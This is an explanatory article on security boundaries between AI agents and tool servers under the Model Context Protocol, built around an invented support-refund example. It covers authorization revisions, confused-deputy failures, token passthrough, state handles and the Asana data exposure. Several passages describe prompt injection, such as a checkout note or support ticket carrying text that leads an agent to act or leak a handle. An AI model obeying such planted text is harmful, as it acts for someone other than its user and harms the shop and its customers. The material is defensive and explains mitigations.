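# Security boundaries between AI agents and privileged tools or systems

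## How an AI agent reaches a real system through a tool server

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function, such as looking up an order, querying a database or merging a change into a code repository. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools and carries out the calls, and the database, service or machine it acts on is the downstream system. Many agents reach their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 49,562 records in the official registry of servers in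 October 2026.

A tool server turns a model's output into changes in a real system. This makes it a security boundary, where software can refuse a request before it transfers money or deletes data.

### The parts, and where the credentials sit

A request starts when a person types into a host, the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop. For each tool server, the host creates a client, a component that connects only to that server. The model reads the person's request and names a tool, the client sends the call, the server acts on the downstream system, and the result returns by the same path. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server receives only what the client sends it. This protects the user's privacy, but it also leaves the server without the reason for a call.

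The client and the tool server usually each hold a credential. The client holds an access token, which lets its holder call a service within stated limits. The permissions the token carries are called its scope. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has housed MCP since December 2025, a separate authorization server issues the token, the assistant presents it, and the tool server validates it. The tool server's own credential gives it access to the downstream system. In November 2025 the developer peteski22 showed, in *MCP's identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, that the official servers for GitHub, Grafana and Stripe all took this kind of credential from their operator at start-up.

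The model holds neither. It produces text that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and other software carries out the call. A key can still reach the model if somebody pastes one into the conversation or leaves one in a file that the agent reads, but the protocol never requires this. Keeping the key from the model protects less than it may seem to, because a model that can direct the software holding the key has little need for the key itself.

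How much the tokens matter depends on where the server runs. A local server runs on the user's own machine. The client starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio), and the server takes any credentials it needs from its environment. The operating system imposes the only real limits on the server. Unless someone has deliberately restricted it, it has the same rights as the user, so it can delete any folder that the user can. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the stdio channel "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the client has launched it.

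A remote server typically serves many clients over a network, so it has to tell them apart, which it does with access tokens. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol even for remote servers, so a server that requires no token can still conform to the standard.

### A $40 refund, step by step

In an invented example, Dana works in customer support at an online shop, and her AI agent connects to the shop's remote tool server. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. Dana tells the agent to look up order A-1182 and refund it.

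The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The list has two entries, `find_order` and `issue_refund`, and the second looks like this, in the format that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a paid order to the card that paid for it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
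      "amount_usd": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"]
  }
}
```

The tool description is text from the server that explains what the tool does and how to call it. The host gives the model this description along with Dana's message. The description doesn't enforce any restrictions, but the server can leave a tool off the list if the caller's token doesn't permit its use.

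The model picks `find_order` and supplies the order number. The client sends the call, the server reads the order database, and back comes a record: one kettle, $40, paid by card, delivered on Tuesday, plus a note that the customer typed at checkout. The host adds all of this to the text that the model reads. Now the model picks the refund tool, and the client sends:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
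  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1182", "amount_usd": 40 }
  }
}
```

The server has several duties at this point. It must validate the arguments and apply its access rules, which for this shop means checking Dana's token and her right to refund this order. Then it calls the payment company with its own key and returns a result:

```json
{
  "content": [
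    { "type": "text", "text": "Refunded $40.00 on order A-1182." }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

The model reads the result and writes Dana a sentence to tell her that the refund went through.

These snippets omit some of the surrounding data. Since the July 2026 revision, every request also includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities, so the server can interpret it on its own. Earlier versions began with a handshake instead. Wang and colleagues found that 73 percent of the remote servers in their random sample whose version they could observe in November 2026 answered only in the older form.

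### Six questions about the same call

Dana's refund went through without a problem, but that depended on several things being right. Six questions apply to any such call: who is calling (identity), what they may do (authority), what text shaped the request (context), whether it matches what the person wanted (intent), what it will change (side effects) and what record it leaves (evidence). The questions are separate because any one of them can have a bad answer while the other five look fine.

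Suppose a contractor who left in June still has a copy of Dana's token and uses it to refund $40 to a customer whose kettle really did crack. The token permits refunds, no stray text has influenced the model, the contractor intends this exact refund, and the money moves only once. The failure is one of identity: the contractor acts as Dana, and the log records every step under Dana's name. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which reviewed the protocol as it stood in May 2026, describes many implementations that omit authentication entirely. Those implementations cannot detect even a cruder impostor, such as someone with no token at all.

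Now suppose the caller really is Dana, but her junior post allows her only to read orders, not refund them. The server confirms that her token is genuine but doesn't check whether its scope authorizes refunds. It then issues the refund with its own payment key, which works for any order in the shop. The usual protection is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that a token start with low-risk permissions, such as reading, and gain more only when a privileged operation is first attempted. A thief who steals a token with few permissions can do little with it. Scope alone is not enough, however, because a permission called "refunds" covers a $4,000 refund as well as a $40 one. The same guidance lists trusting a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

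A failure of context is harder to isolate because intent usually fails with it. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user, and it usually leads to something the user did not want. But suppose the customer's checkout note contains a line addressed to the agent, and the model issues the refund because of that line, when Dana had asked for the same refund anyway. The right customer gets the right sum, but only by luck, because someone other than Dana chose the action. The call that reaches the server looks exactly like one made at Dana's request.

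A model may decide on an action the user never intended even when no one is acting maliciously, as the software company Red Hat points out in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) understanding security risks and controls*. For example, Dana types "sort this out for the customer", meaning a replacement kettle, and the model chooses a refund. The obvious remedy is to ask Dana first. A human should always be able to deny a call under MCP, but the protocol doesn't prescribe how to involve one. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP and notes that their developers have no conventions for human oversight to follow. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives servers a standard way to ask. A server can answer a call with a request for confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the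 person's answer attached.

A lost reply can cause a side effect to happen twice. The server issues the refund, the network drops the response, the client tries again, and the customer receives two refunds totaling $80. Dana was authorized to make the call, but she intended only one refund. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it changes nothing beyond the first time, and the NSA points out that MCP does not directly enforce this property. The shop has to build it in, for instance by having the server reject a second refund on an order already refunded in full.

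Finally, every part of the refund may be correct, but when an auditor asks three months later who approved it, the server has recorded only that a request came in. The shop needed an audit log, a record of who called what, with which arguments and what result, kept where the agent cannot alter it. The NSA found that many implementations log nothing, or only minimal operational data. The missing log does not harm this customer, but without it nobody can go back and answer the other five questions.

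### Hardy's compiler

The failure of authority, in which the server used its own payment key for someone who had no right to a refund, is called the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), where he told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to SYSX and let it overwrite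 the company's billing information.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. Making the compiler refuse any file in SYSX would block some users who had legitimate access to that directory and might want their output there. Making it refuse the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have to keep extending the list. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the company, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

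A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority on their behalf. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user would not have one.

The shop's tool server is in much the same position as the compiler. Its payment key works for every order, but Dana's token may cover only some, and the order number in the call is just a name, like the name of the billing file. A server can also issue state handles, which are identifiers that let later calls refer to the same piece of work. According to the *Tools* pages of the Model Context Protocol, such a handle is "a name, not a capability" where the server authenticates its callers, and the server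 should check the caller's right to it on every call. Flaws in how some proxy servers obtain consent are another variant of Hardy's problem.

### Why a model is not an ordinary API client

An ordinary API client is a program that calls another program's interface in ways its programmers chose in advance. If the shop's website issues refunds, a programmer decided which click triggers which call. A customer's note can fill a field, but it cannot turn a lookup into a refund unless the software has a bug. The best-known bug of this kind is SQL injection, in which a database executes a piece of data as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

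A language model has no internal separation between instructions and data. Dana's request, the tool descriptions, the order record and the customer's note reach it as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. In a December 2025 assessment quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that for a model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token here is a fragment of text, not an access token). Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to rank instructions above data, or mark the data as data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it, and suggests that engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". This argument about how models work is a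 reason not to expect the kind of cure that SQL injection has, but it leaves open how rare these measures can make successful attacks.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler is also limited, because an agent's choice of action comes from the mixed text. The compiler's programmers knew whose authority they meant to use for each write and lacked only a way to express it. Capabilities would still help an agent, because a permission that covers only order A-1182 prevents a planted note from causing a refund on another order, but the permission cannot show whether anyone wanted A-1182 refunded.

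A valid token and well-formed arguments are fair evidence that somebody intended a call from the shop's website, but when the call comes from Dana's agent, they show only that a client holding her token sent it. The server can't check what led to the call, because the conversation stays with the host. The server can still limit what each call can do, for example by capping a refund at the price of the order or holding a large refund until Dana confirms it.

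## How the Model Context Protocol came to check who is calling

When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, the core specification did not include authentication or authorization, so servers had no standard way to check who was calling them. Each client and server could agree on their own method. The maintainers have since added a procedure based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password.

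### The five revisions

The July 2026 release was the protocol's fifth, by the count in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

| Revision | What it changed on authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization in the core protocol |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, in which the tool server could also issue the tokens |
| June 2025 | Tool servers only check tokens; clients must name the server for which they want a token |
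| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves (Client ID Metadata Documents); more ways to find the authorization server; requests for extra permissions when a call needs them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check who issued a login response when the response names its issuer, and must keep client credentials separate for each authorization server; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated |

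The March 2025 changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the OAuth framework as its first major change. The framework gave tool server developers a lot of work. In the main example in that month's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the tool server also issues the tokens, and a client that found no other directions looked for the login and token pages on the tool server's own domain. The specification allowed a separate authorization server, but a developer who followed the example would end up running a login system to offer a refund tool.

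The June revision separated the job of issuing access tokens from the job of checking them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), tool servers became OAuth "resource servers", which validate tokens that an authorization server has issued. Aaron Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, wrote that tool servers were "no longer responsible for issuing access tokens or handling user authentication". A company may still run both kinds of server, but it can also use its existing login service to issue the tokens.

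Later revisions refined this arrangement. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for November 2025 adds support for finding authorization servers through OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The July 2026 *Key Changes* mostly covers other matters, such as the removal of the opening handshake, but two smaller changes make clients check more carefully which authorization server they are dealing with.

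### A first connection, step by step

Before Dana's agent could refund the kettle, its client needed a token that the shop's tool server would accept. Under the July 2026 revision, the client can start with only the server's address. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the steps.

The client sends an ordinary request without a token, and the server refuses it with HTTP status 401 ("unauthorized"). Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that this is correct behavior. The refusal keeps out anonymous callers, and it can also include a link to information about the server's authorization and a list of the scopes the call needs. A client with that list has no reason to request more. Without it, the client requests every scope in the server's published metadata, so publishing all the scopes there can lead to very broad tokens.

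The client then fetches the tool server's metadata document, which lists at least one authorization server. For the shop, this is the login service where staff already have accounts. The client therefore doesn't have to work out the login service's address or rely on one that somebody pasted into a settings file. A second document from the login service lists its login and token pages.

Every authorization server has an identifier called its issuer, which is a web address. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in a server's metadata document to be identical to the one the client used to find the document. Otherwise an attacker could publish a document on their own site under the name of a shop's login service, and the client would record the wrong name for the server it was dealing with.

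Next the client identifies itself to the login service, so that Dana's consent applies to one named application. The client opens her browser, where she signs in, then reviews and approves the request. The login service sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, a string the client can exchange for a token. The service may send the code only to an address that exactly matches one registered for that client, which stops an altered link from sending Dana and her code to an attacker's site.

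Someone might still intercept the code, but PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless. Before opening the browser, the client generates a secret and sends the login service only a hash of it, from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. The client reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, and the login service checks it against the hash. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to refuse to proceed if the login service doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

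### The issuer check

PKCE fails if the client gives the secret to an attacker. Suppose Dana's client also connects to a hobby project whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to treat a code from the shop's login service as one from the attacker's server. The client then sends the code and the PKCE secret to the attacker for exchange. According to the maintainers' post on the July release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this kind of attack is more prevalent in MCP because a single client deals with many servers.

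To defend against this, the authorization server sends its issuer identifier with the code, in a parameter called `iss`. Authorization servers SHOULD send `iss` (a strong recommendation), and clients MUST validate it when it is present (a requirement). The client compares it, character for character, with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser, and must not exchange the code if the two differ. In the mix-up, `iss` would identify the shop's login service, but the client would have recorded the attacker's server, so it would stop.

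When a response lacks `iss`, the client must reject it if the authorization server declared in its metadata that it would include the parameter. Otherwise, the client proceeds.

Short accounts of the release tend to omit this condition. The Model Context Protocol announcement states that clients must validate `iss` before redeeming a code and that this fixes the vulnerability, but it doesn't mention responses that have no `iss`. Dissanayaka writes that the check "slams the door" on the attack, though the same passage correctly limits the duty to responses that include the parameter. The protocol's security guidance does warn that the check gives no protection when an honest authorization server doesn't send `iss`. Dana's safety therefore depends on the shop's login service following the recommendation to send `iss`, which her client's developer can't control. The maintainers expect a future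 revision to change that recommendation from a SHOULD to a MUST.

### A token for one server

The client must also name the tool server where it will use the token. It does this in a parameter called `resource`, which it sends both when it opens the login page and when it exchanges the code for the token. The authorization server can then record that tool server in the token as its audience, the only service that should accept the token.

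To see what this prevents, suppose the hobby project names the shop's login service as its own authorization server. Dana approves the connection, and her client obtains a token and sends it to the hobby project. If the token had no audience and the shop's server didn't check for one, the owner of the hobby project could use it to call the shop's server as Dana. If the token's audience is the hobby project and the shop's server checks, the server will reject it. Dissanayaka describes confusion over audiences as the most common exploit in production.

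The client must always send the `resource` parameter, but the token is bound to the tool server only if the authorization server supports this. If it doesn't, the tool server must find another way to verify that the token was meant for it, or refuse the token.

Once it has the token, the client repeats its original request. It sends the token in a header with every request, and the shop's server must validate it each time before doing any work. The server must reject a token that has expired or was issued for another service. It also may not forward Dana's token to the payment company, a practice known as token passthrough.

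If the token is genuine but doesn't cover the call, the server should answer with status 403 ("forbidden") and name the scopes the call needs. Suppose Dana's token covers only reading orders and her agent attempts the refund. The client asks the login service for a token that covers both, then tries the refund again. Dana may have to approve another consent screen. The specification limits the client to a few such attempts, so that a denied permission doesn't lead to endless prompts.

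### Why the maintainers turned away from Dynamic Client Registration

In older uses of OAuth, a developer registers an application by hand with each service and receives a client ID. This doesn't suit MCP, because any client may connect to a server it has never used before. The March 2025 specification therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to the authorization server and automatically receives an ID.

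The drawback of this convenience, as Dissanayaka explains, is that the authorization server has to store a record for every client that ever registers, including those that connect once and never return. The IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, mentions managing this data and cleaning up inactive clients in its draft of the alternative. The record also does little to identify the caller, because an unknown client supplies its own name.

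That alternative is the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's ID is a web address where the application's developer publishes a short document listing the application's name and the addresses that may receive its codes. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the ID inside the document matches the web address exactly and that the document lists the address the client gave for receiving its code. Nobody has to register the client, and the same ID works at every authorization server that supports the method.

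The change improves security by relying on the client's domain. An attacker can register a client under the name of a well-known application, but can't publish a document on that application's domain without taking control of it. The Model Context Protocol proposal lets an open service accept any client and a protected one accept only clients from domains it trusts.

This works less well for desktop applications. They commonly receive their codes at `localhost`, which means the user's own machine, and the document can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program on Dana's laptop could present a real application's ID, and the consent screen would show the real application's name. The authorization server must display the host name of the receiving address, and the specification recommends an additional warning for applications that receive codes only at `localhost`. But a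 legitimate desktop application would trigger the same warning, so it does little to help Dana tell the two apart.

Dynamic Client Registration still works. The November 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol (2025) reduced it from a recommendation to an option, and the July 2026 revision deprecated it. Under their own policy, the maintainers must wait at least twelve months after deprecation before removing it. A client that supports every method should use an ID registered in advance if it has one, otherwise a metadata document, and dynamic registration only if neither is available. If it can't use any of these, it asks the user to enter the details.

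### Consent by the employer

Individual consent suits people who connect their own accounts, but in a company every employee has to approve every server separately. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Paul Carleton, 2026) calls authorization and repeated consent prompts one of the biggest pain points for enterprises. The extension of the same name, which became stable on June 18, 2026, lets a company approve servers centrally. It grew out of Cross App Access, a method that entered MCP alongside the November 2025 revision, according to Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security*.

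Under the extension, Dana signs in to her client once with her company account. When the client needs the refund server, it requests a signed statement called an ID-JAG from the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins. The client then exchanges the ID-JAG for an ordinary access token at the refund server's authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* leaves the policy decision to the identity provider. If the provider refuses to issue an ID-JAG, the client has nothing to exchange for an access token.

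Dana sees no consent screen for the refund server because an administrator has already made the choice for her. This saves her from approving prompts she might not have read, but it also removes a chance for her to notice something odd.

The company can also end an employee's access in one place. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, this takes effect immediately across all clients, but a token that a client already holds may still work until it expires, unless the tool server checks with the authorization server on each call. Central revocation also wouldn't stop the contractor who kept a copy of Dana's token, since Dana still works at the shop. Short token lifetimes would limit the damage he could do, which is why the specification recommends them.

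At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider, and the Model Context Protocol announcement named Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients. Parecki later counted 12 identity providers, 11 clients, and 34 applications and MCP servers that supported Cross App Access. Clients have to support the extension explicitly, and it is never active by default, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

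### What a client risks by following directions

Discovery spares Dana from configuring anything, but her client must fetch data from addresses supplied by an unfamiliar server, including those of the metadata document, the authorization server and the authorization server's pages. A malicious server can point any of these addresses at a machine inside the client's network, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

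The danger is greatest when the client runs in a data center, where it may reach internal services that an outsider can't, including the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Error messages may then reveal what the client retrieves to the attacker. Comparing issuers doesn't prevent this, because the client has to fetch the document before it can compare them.

The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires developers of clients that run on servers to consider this risk and take suitable measures. It leaves the choice to them because networks differ, but recommends that clients require encrypted connections, refuse private network addresses and apply the same rules to redirects. An address check can still fail if a domain points to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later, so the guidance also suggests sending discovery traffic through a proxy that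 blocks internal destinations.

Client ID Metadata Documents create the same problem for authorization servers, which now fetch from addresses that unknown clients supply. Moving away from Dynamic Client Registration reduced what these servers have to store, but they now have to secure these requests.

### Servers that ask for no token

These authorization rules apply only where a server's operator turns them on. The March 2025 specification made authorization optional, and the July 2026 version still does. Implementers also take time to adopt new revisions. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version.

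Censys, a company that scans the public internet, looked for MCP servers that answer anyone. Its probe connected to every MCP service it could find and requested lists of tools, data sources and prompt templates, but never ran a tool. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 such services at 8,758 IP addresses as of April 28, 2026. Of these services, 11,379 offered at least one tool. Censys had started collecting the data only four days earlier, and by May 6 its dataset had more than 21,000 servers. Some of that increase must come from the scan reaching more of the internet.

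Judging by the names of their tools, 1,056 of the services gave direct access to databases and 687 gave control over a computer system. About 90 services listed tools with names such as `run_command`. Censys argues that its scanner couldn't have read these lists if the servers had properly implemented MCP's authorization.

However, a listed tool may not work, or may require a separate key when called. One server that appeared to expose a company's production database settings and API keys was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test. Others offered news or weather, which their operators may have meant to be public. The count also leaves out servers that rejected the probe, so it can't show what share of all MCP servers are open.

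Censys found that 89.4 percent of the services used the March 2025 version, which it mistakenly called current even though two newer revisions had come out by then. The figure may partly reflect which version the probe proposed, because MCP servers of that period normally answered in the client's proposed version if they supported it.

### What a valid token leaves unsettled

A server that follows the whole procedure has verified that Dana approved a particular application and that the token is meant for this server. It must still determine which tools she may use. MCP doesn't specify which scopes permit which tools, so the shop's developer must write the rule that `issue_refund` requires permission to make refunds.

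The token also doesn't show whether a person or an agent is acting. The server can receive the same call with the same token whether Dana presses a refund button in an application or the model in that application initiates the refund. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records consent only once, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the person never imagined. A Client ID Metadata Document doesn't solve this, because it identifies the application but doesn't authenticate the particular agent running in it. It is even harder to tell who is acting when one agent hands work to another.

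Under the specification, local servers should not follow this procedure. They take their credentials from their environment instead. If Dana starts a local server with a key that her whole team shares, every call reaches the downstream system under that key, and the system can't tell from the key whether Dana, a colleague at her desk or her agent made the call.

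## Servers that act for many users at once

On June 4, 2025, the project management software company Asana discovered a bug in its MCP server that could have shown customers each other's data. Asana had launched the server on May 1 so that AI assistants such as ChatGPT could look up and manage a customer's work. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), the bug appears to date from that release.

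Asana told customers that users of the server might have accessed "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects" belonging to other organizations. Each user's own permissions still limited what they could access. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, blames incomplete access control, which let users open other customers' data if it was of a type they were allowed to see. If that is right, the server checked whether a user could read that type of data but not which organization the data belonged to.

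Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected, out of more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. This is probably the number of customers at risk, since Asana notified every customer with a user of the MCP server. The evidence does not fully support TechRadar's statement that the tool was leaking data for a month. There was no attack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Asana later told investors that a flaw in its implementation had "potentially" made some customers' data accessible to others.

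Asana took the server down, fixed the code and brought the server back on June 17. It also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand, and offered them logs of their users' activity. It did not notify customers until June 16, twelve days after the discovery. Before that day, it described the outage as "maintenance", according to the copy of its status page in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

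A valid login doesn't prevent this kind of failure. A server that works for many customers can reach all of their data, so it must determine whose permissions apply on every call. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes other ways a shared server can get this wrong, starting with how it handles consent.

### Consent reused for a stranger

Some tool servers are proxies, which give agents access to another company's service. Suppose Dana's shop keeps its accounts with an online bookkeeping service, and her agent reaches them through a proxy. The proxy uses the same client ID at the bookkeeping service for every application that connects through it. Dana approves access once, and the bookkeeping service stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again.

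A stranger registers their own client with the proxy and gets Dana to click a link that starts a login for that client. The bookkeeping service recognizes the proxy's client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen. The proxy sends its authorization code to the stranger's client, which exchanges it for a token. The stranger can now read the shop's accounts as Dana.

The login checks described earlier don't catch this. The code goes to the address registered for the client, but the stranger chose that address. PKCE doesn't help, because the stranger's client started the login and holds the secret. The token also has the right audience. Dana consented to a different application, and the proxy is a confused deputy that uses her consent for the stranger.

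The proxy can fix this by asking for consent separately for each client. The guidance requires it to keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and to check it before sending the user on to the other service. If the client is not on the user's list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. The address is the most useful of these, since a client that registers itself can pick any name.

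Small mistakes can undo this protection. If the proxy stores Dana's approval in a cookie, the cookie must name the client she approved. A cookie that records only that she consented would recreate the original flaw. The proxy must also wait until she has approved the client before it sets the random value in her browser that links the start of a login to its end. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the consent page.

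Per-client consent still works only if Dana reads the consent page. As the guidance describes it, the attack also requires Dynamic Client Registration, so it threatens only proxies that still support that method.

### Why a server may not forward the user's token

The shop's tool server could forward Dana's token to the payment company instead of using its own key. This might seem safer because the server would no longer need a key that works for every order, and the payment company could apply Dana's own permissions.

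This works only if the payment company accepts the token that Dana's client holds. The client could then send the token straight to the payment company and skip the tool server. If the tool server enforces the shop's $100 cap on refunds by junior staff, the client could bypass the cap this way. It could also bypass the server's monitoring and its limits on the number of calls.

Forwarding also makes a stolen token more useful. If a server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use the server to extract data from the service behind it. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the tokens it receives to access the others.

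The logs also become less reliable. The tool server may be unable to read a token meant for another service, and then it can't tell which client is calling. The payment company's log may attribute the refund to a source other than the server that sent the request. An investigator would then have no reliable way to match the two logs.

MCP bans token passthrough for these reasons. The ban covers even a simple proxy with no limits to bypass, because its operator may want to add some later.

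The ban gives the tool server more responsibility. If it uses its own key, only the tool server can check Dana's right to a refund, and only its log can connect the refund to her. If the other service supports it, the tool server can instead get a separate token for each user, as the bookkeeping proxy does. The other service can then refuse a request that exceeds the user's permissions, even if the tool server failed to.

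### How state handles replaced sessions

A server often has to keep track of work that spans several calls, such as filling a shopping basket. Until July 2026, it could do this by issuing a session ID, which the client attached to each later request in a header that never entered the model's context.

Sessions made large services awkward to run. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and each session belonged to the copy that issued it. AWS describes two workarounds, routing each client back to the same copy every time or keeping all sessions in a shared store. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) adds that operators had to preserve sessions whenever they added or removed copies, and clear or move those sessions before an update.

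It was also unclear what a session stood for. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one for as long as the application ran. A shopping basket tied to the session would be lost before the next call in ChatGPT, while on the desktop every conversation in the window would share it. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that sharing a session could let instructions from one conversation influence another.

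The July revision replaced sessions with state handles. A tool such as `create_basket` returns a handle, and the model includes it in later calls as an ordinary argument. Any copy of the server can answer any request, as long as it can look up the basket.

The maintainers consider explicit handles better than hidden sessions, as well as easier to scale. In the release candidate post for the Model Context Protocol (2026), they argue that a model that can see its handles can reason about them, combine them and pass them from one step to the next. Alexander gives the example of several agents that shop together and should fill one basket, but each need their own web browser. With sessions, they had to share both the basket and the browser or neither. With handles, they can share the basket's identifier and keep their browsers separate.

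### Two users and one handle

Suppose the shop's tool server lets staff collect refunds into a batch and send them together. Dana's agent creates a batch, receives the handle `rb_7Kq2xV` and adds 12 refunds worth $610. Dana has a question about one of them, so she pastes the conversation, including the handle, into the support team's chat.

Her colleague Omar copies the handle and has his own agent use it to add a $90 refund for a friend. His token is genuine, was issued for this server, and permits refunds. If the server looks up the batch by its handle alone, it finds Dana's batch and adds the refund. When Dana sends the batch, the friend's $90 goes out on her authority.

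The server knew that the caller was Omar. Its mistake was to treat knowledge of the handle as proof that the batch was his. MCP's guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends that they store each piece of work under both the user and the handle:

```
Saved for Dana:    dana:rb_7Kq2xV  ->  12 refunds, $610
Dana calls again:  dana:rb_7Kq2xV  ->  found
Omar calls:        omar:rb_7Kq2xV  ->  nothing found
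```

The server must take the first half of this key from the verified token. If it took the name from an argument in the call, Omar's agent could supply Dana's name. The guidance also recommends long random handles, which are hard to guess, and handles that expire. Neither would have stopped Omar, because he already had a handle that hadn't expired.

Alexander considers it an advantage that users can share handles with colleagues, but this arrangement prevents that. If Dana wanted Omar to finish her batch, the server would refuse him. To allow it, the shop would need a list of the people who may use each batch. Alexander compares handles to Google document identifiers, which appear in links and browser histories but don't give access to anyone who isn't on the document's list.

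A server without logins can't do any of this because it has no verified user to check against, so anyone who holds the handle can use it. For such servers, Alexander advises generating handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and limiting how long they last.

### The dispute over the stateless design

Commentators agree that developers now have to write these checks, but disagree about how much protection was lost. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, concluded before the release that critical security boundaries would depend entirely on developers. It also credited the revision with ending protocol session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers to users. SecurityWeek, reporting on Akamai's findings, says that servers built on the protocol give attackers more to target, though the protocol itself isn't becoming more vulnerable.

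Backslash Security, a security vendor, overstates the protection that sessions gave when it contrasts them with handles. It says sessions are bound to the user and validated centrally, while handles have no built-in binding and each developer validates them differently. Alexander points out that the session manager in MCP's official Python kit looked up a session by its ID alone and didn't check that the caller had started the session, so any other logged-in user with a leaked ID could take it over. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* likewise gives trusting a session ID as proof of identity as an example of a flaw in MCP servers. The Asana exposure also happened while the protocol still had sessions.

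Sessions did provide some separation, however. The July revision moved long-running jobs, called tasks, into an extension. It also dropped the request that listed them, because without sessions the maintainers saw no safe way to limit the list to the caller's own tasks. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that servers must now tie each task to a verified identity.

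The critics' concern about exposure is better founded. A session ID stayed in a header, whereas handles end up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions one agent gives another, as Alexander acknowledges. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, warns that text planted in a support ticket could get an attacker a valid handle without any contact with the server. But a stolen handle is useful only if the server accepts it from anyone. If the server stores work under the verified user, the attacker can't use the handle to reach that work and is in the same position as Omar.

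The same check also stops the reverse attack, in which a malicious tool response gives Dana's agent a handle that belongs to the attacker. The server would look for the handle among Dana's batches and find nothing. The check can't help if planted text leads her agent to send the wrong one of her own batches, because she owns both.

The number of developers this affects is uncertain. Alexander's proposal includes a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, which a language model sorted by how they use sessions. In 90 percent of them, the application's code never referred to a session ID, and only 2.5 percent stored application data by session. The change therefore requires little new work on most open-source servers. The survey is weaker evidence about commercial services such as Asana's, which serve many companies at once and often keep their code private.

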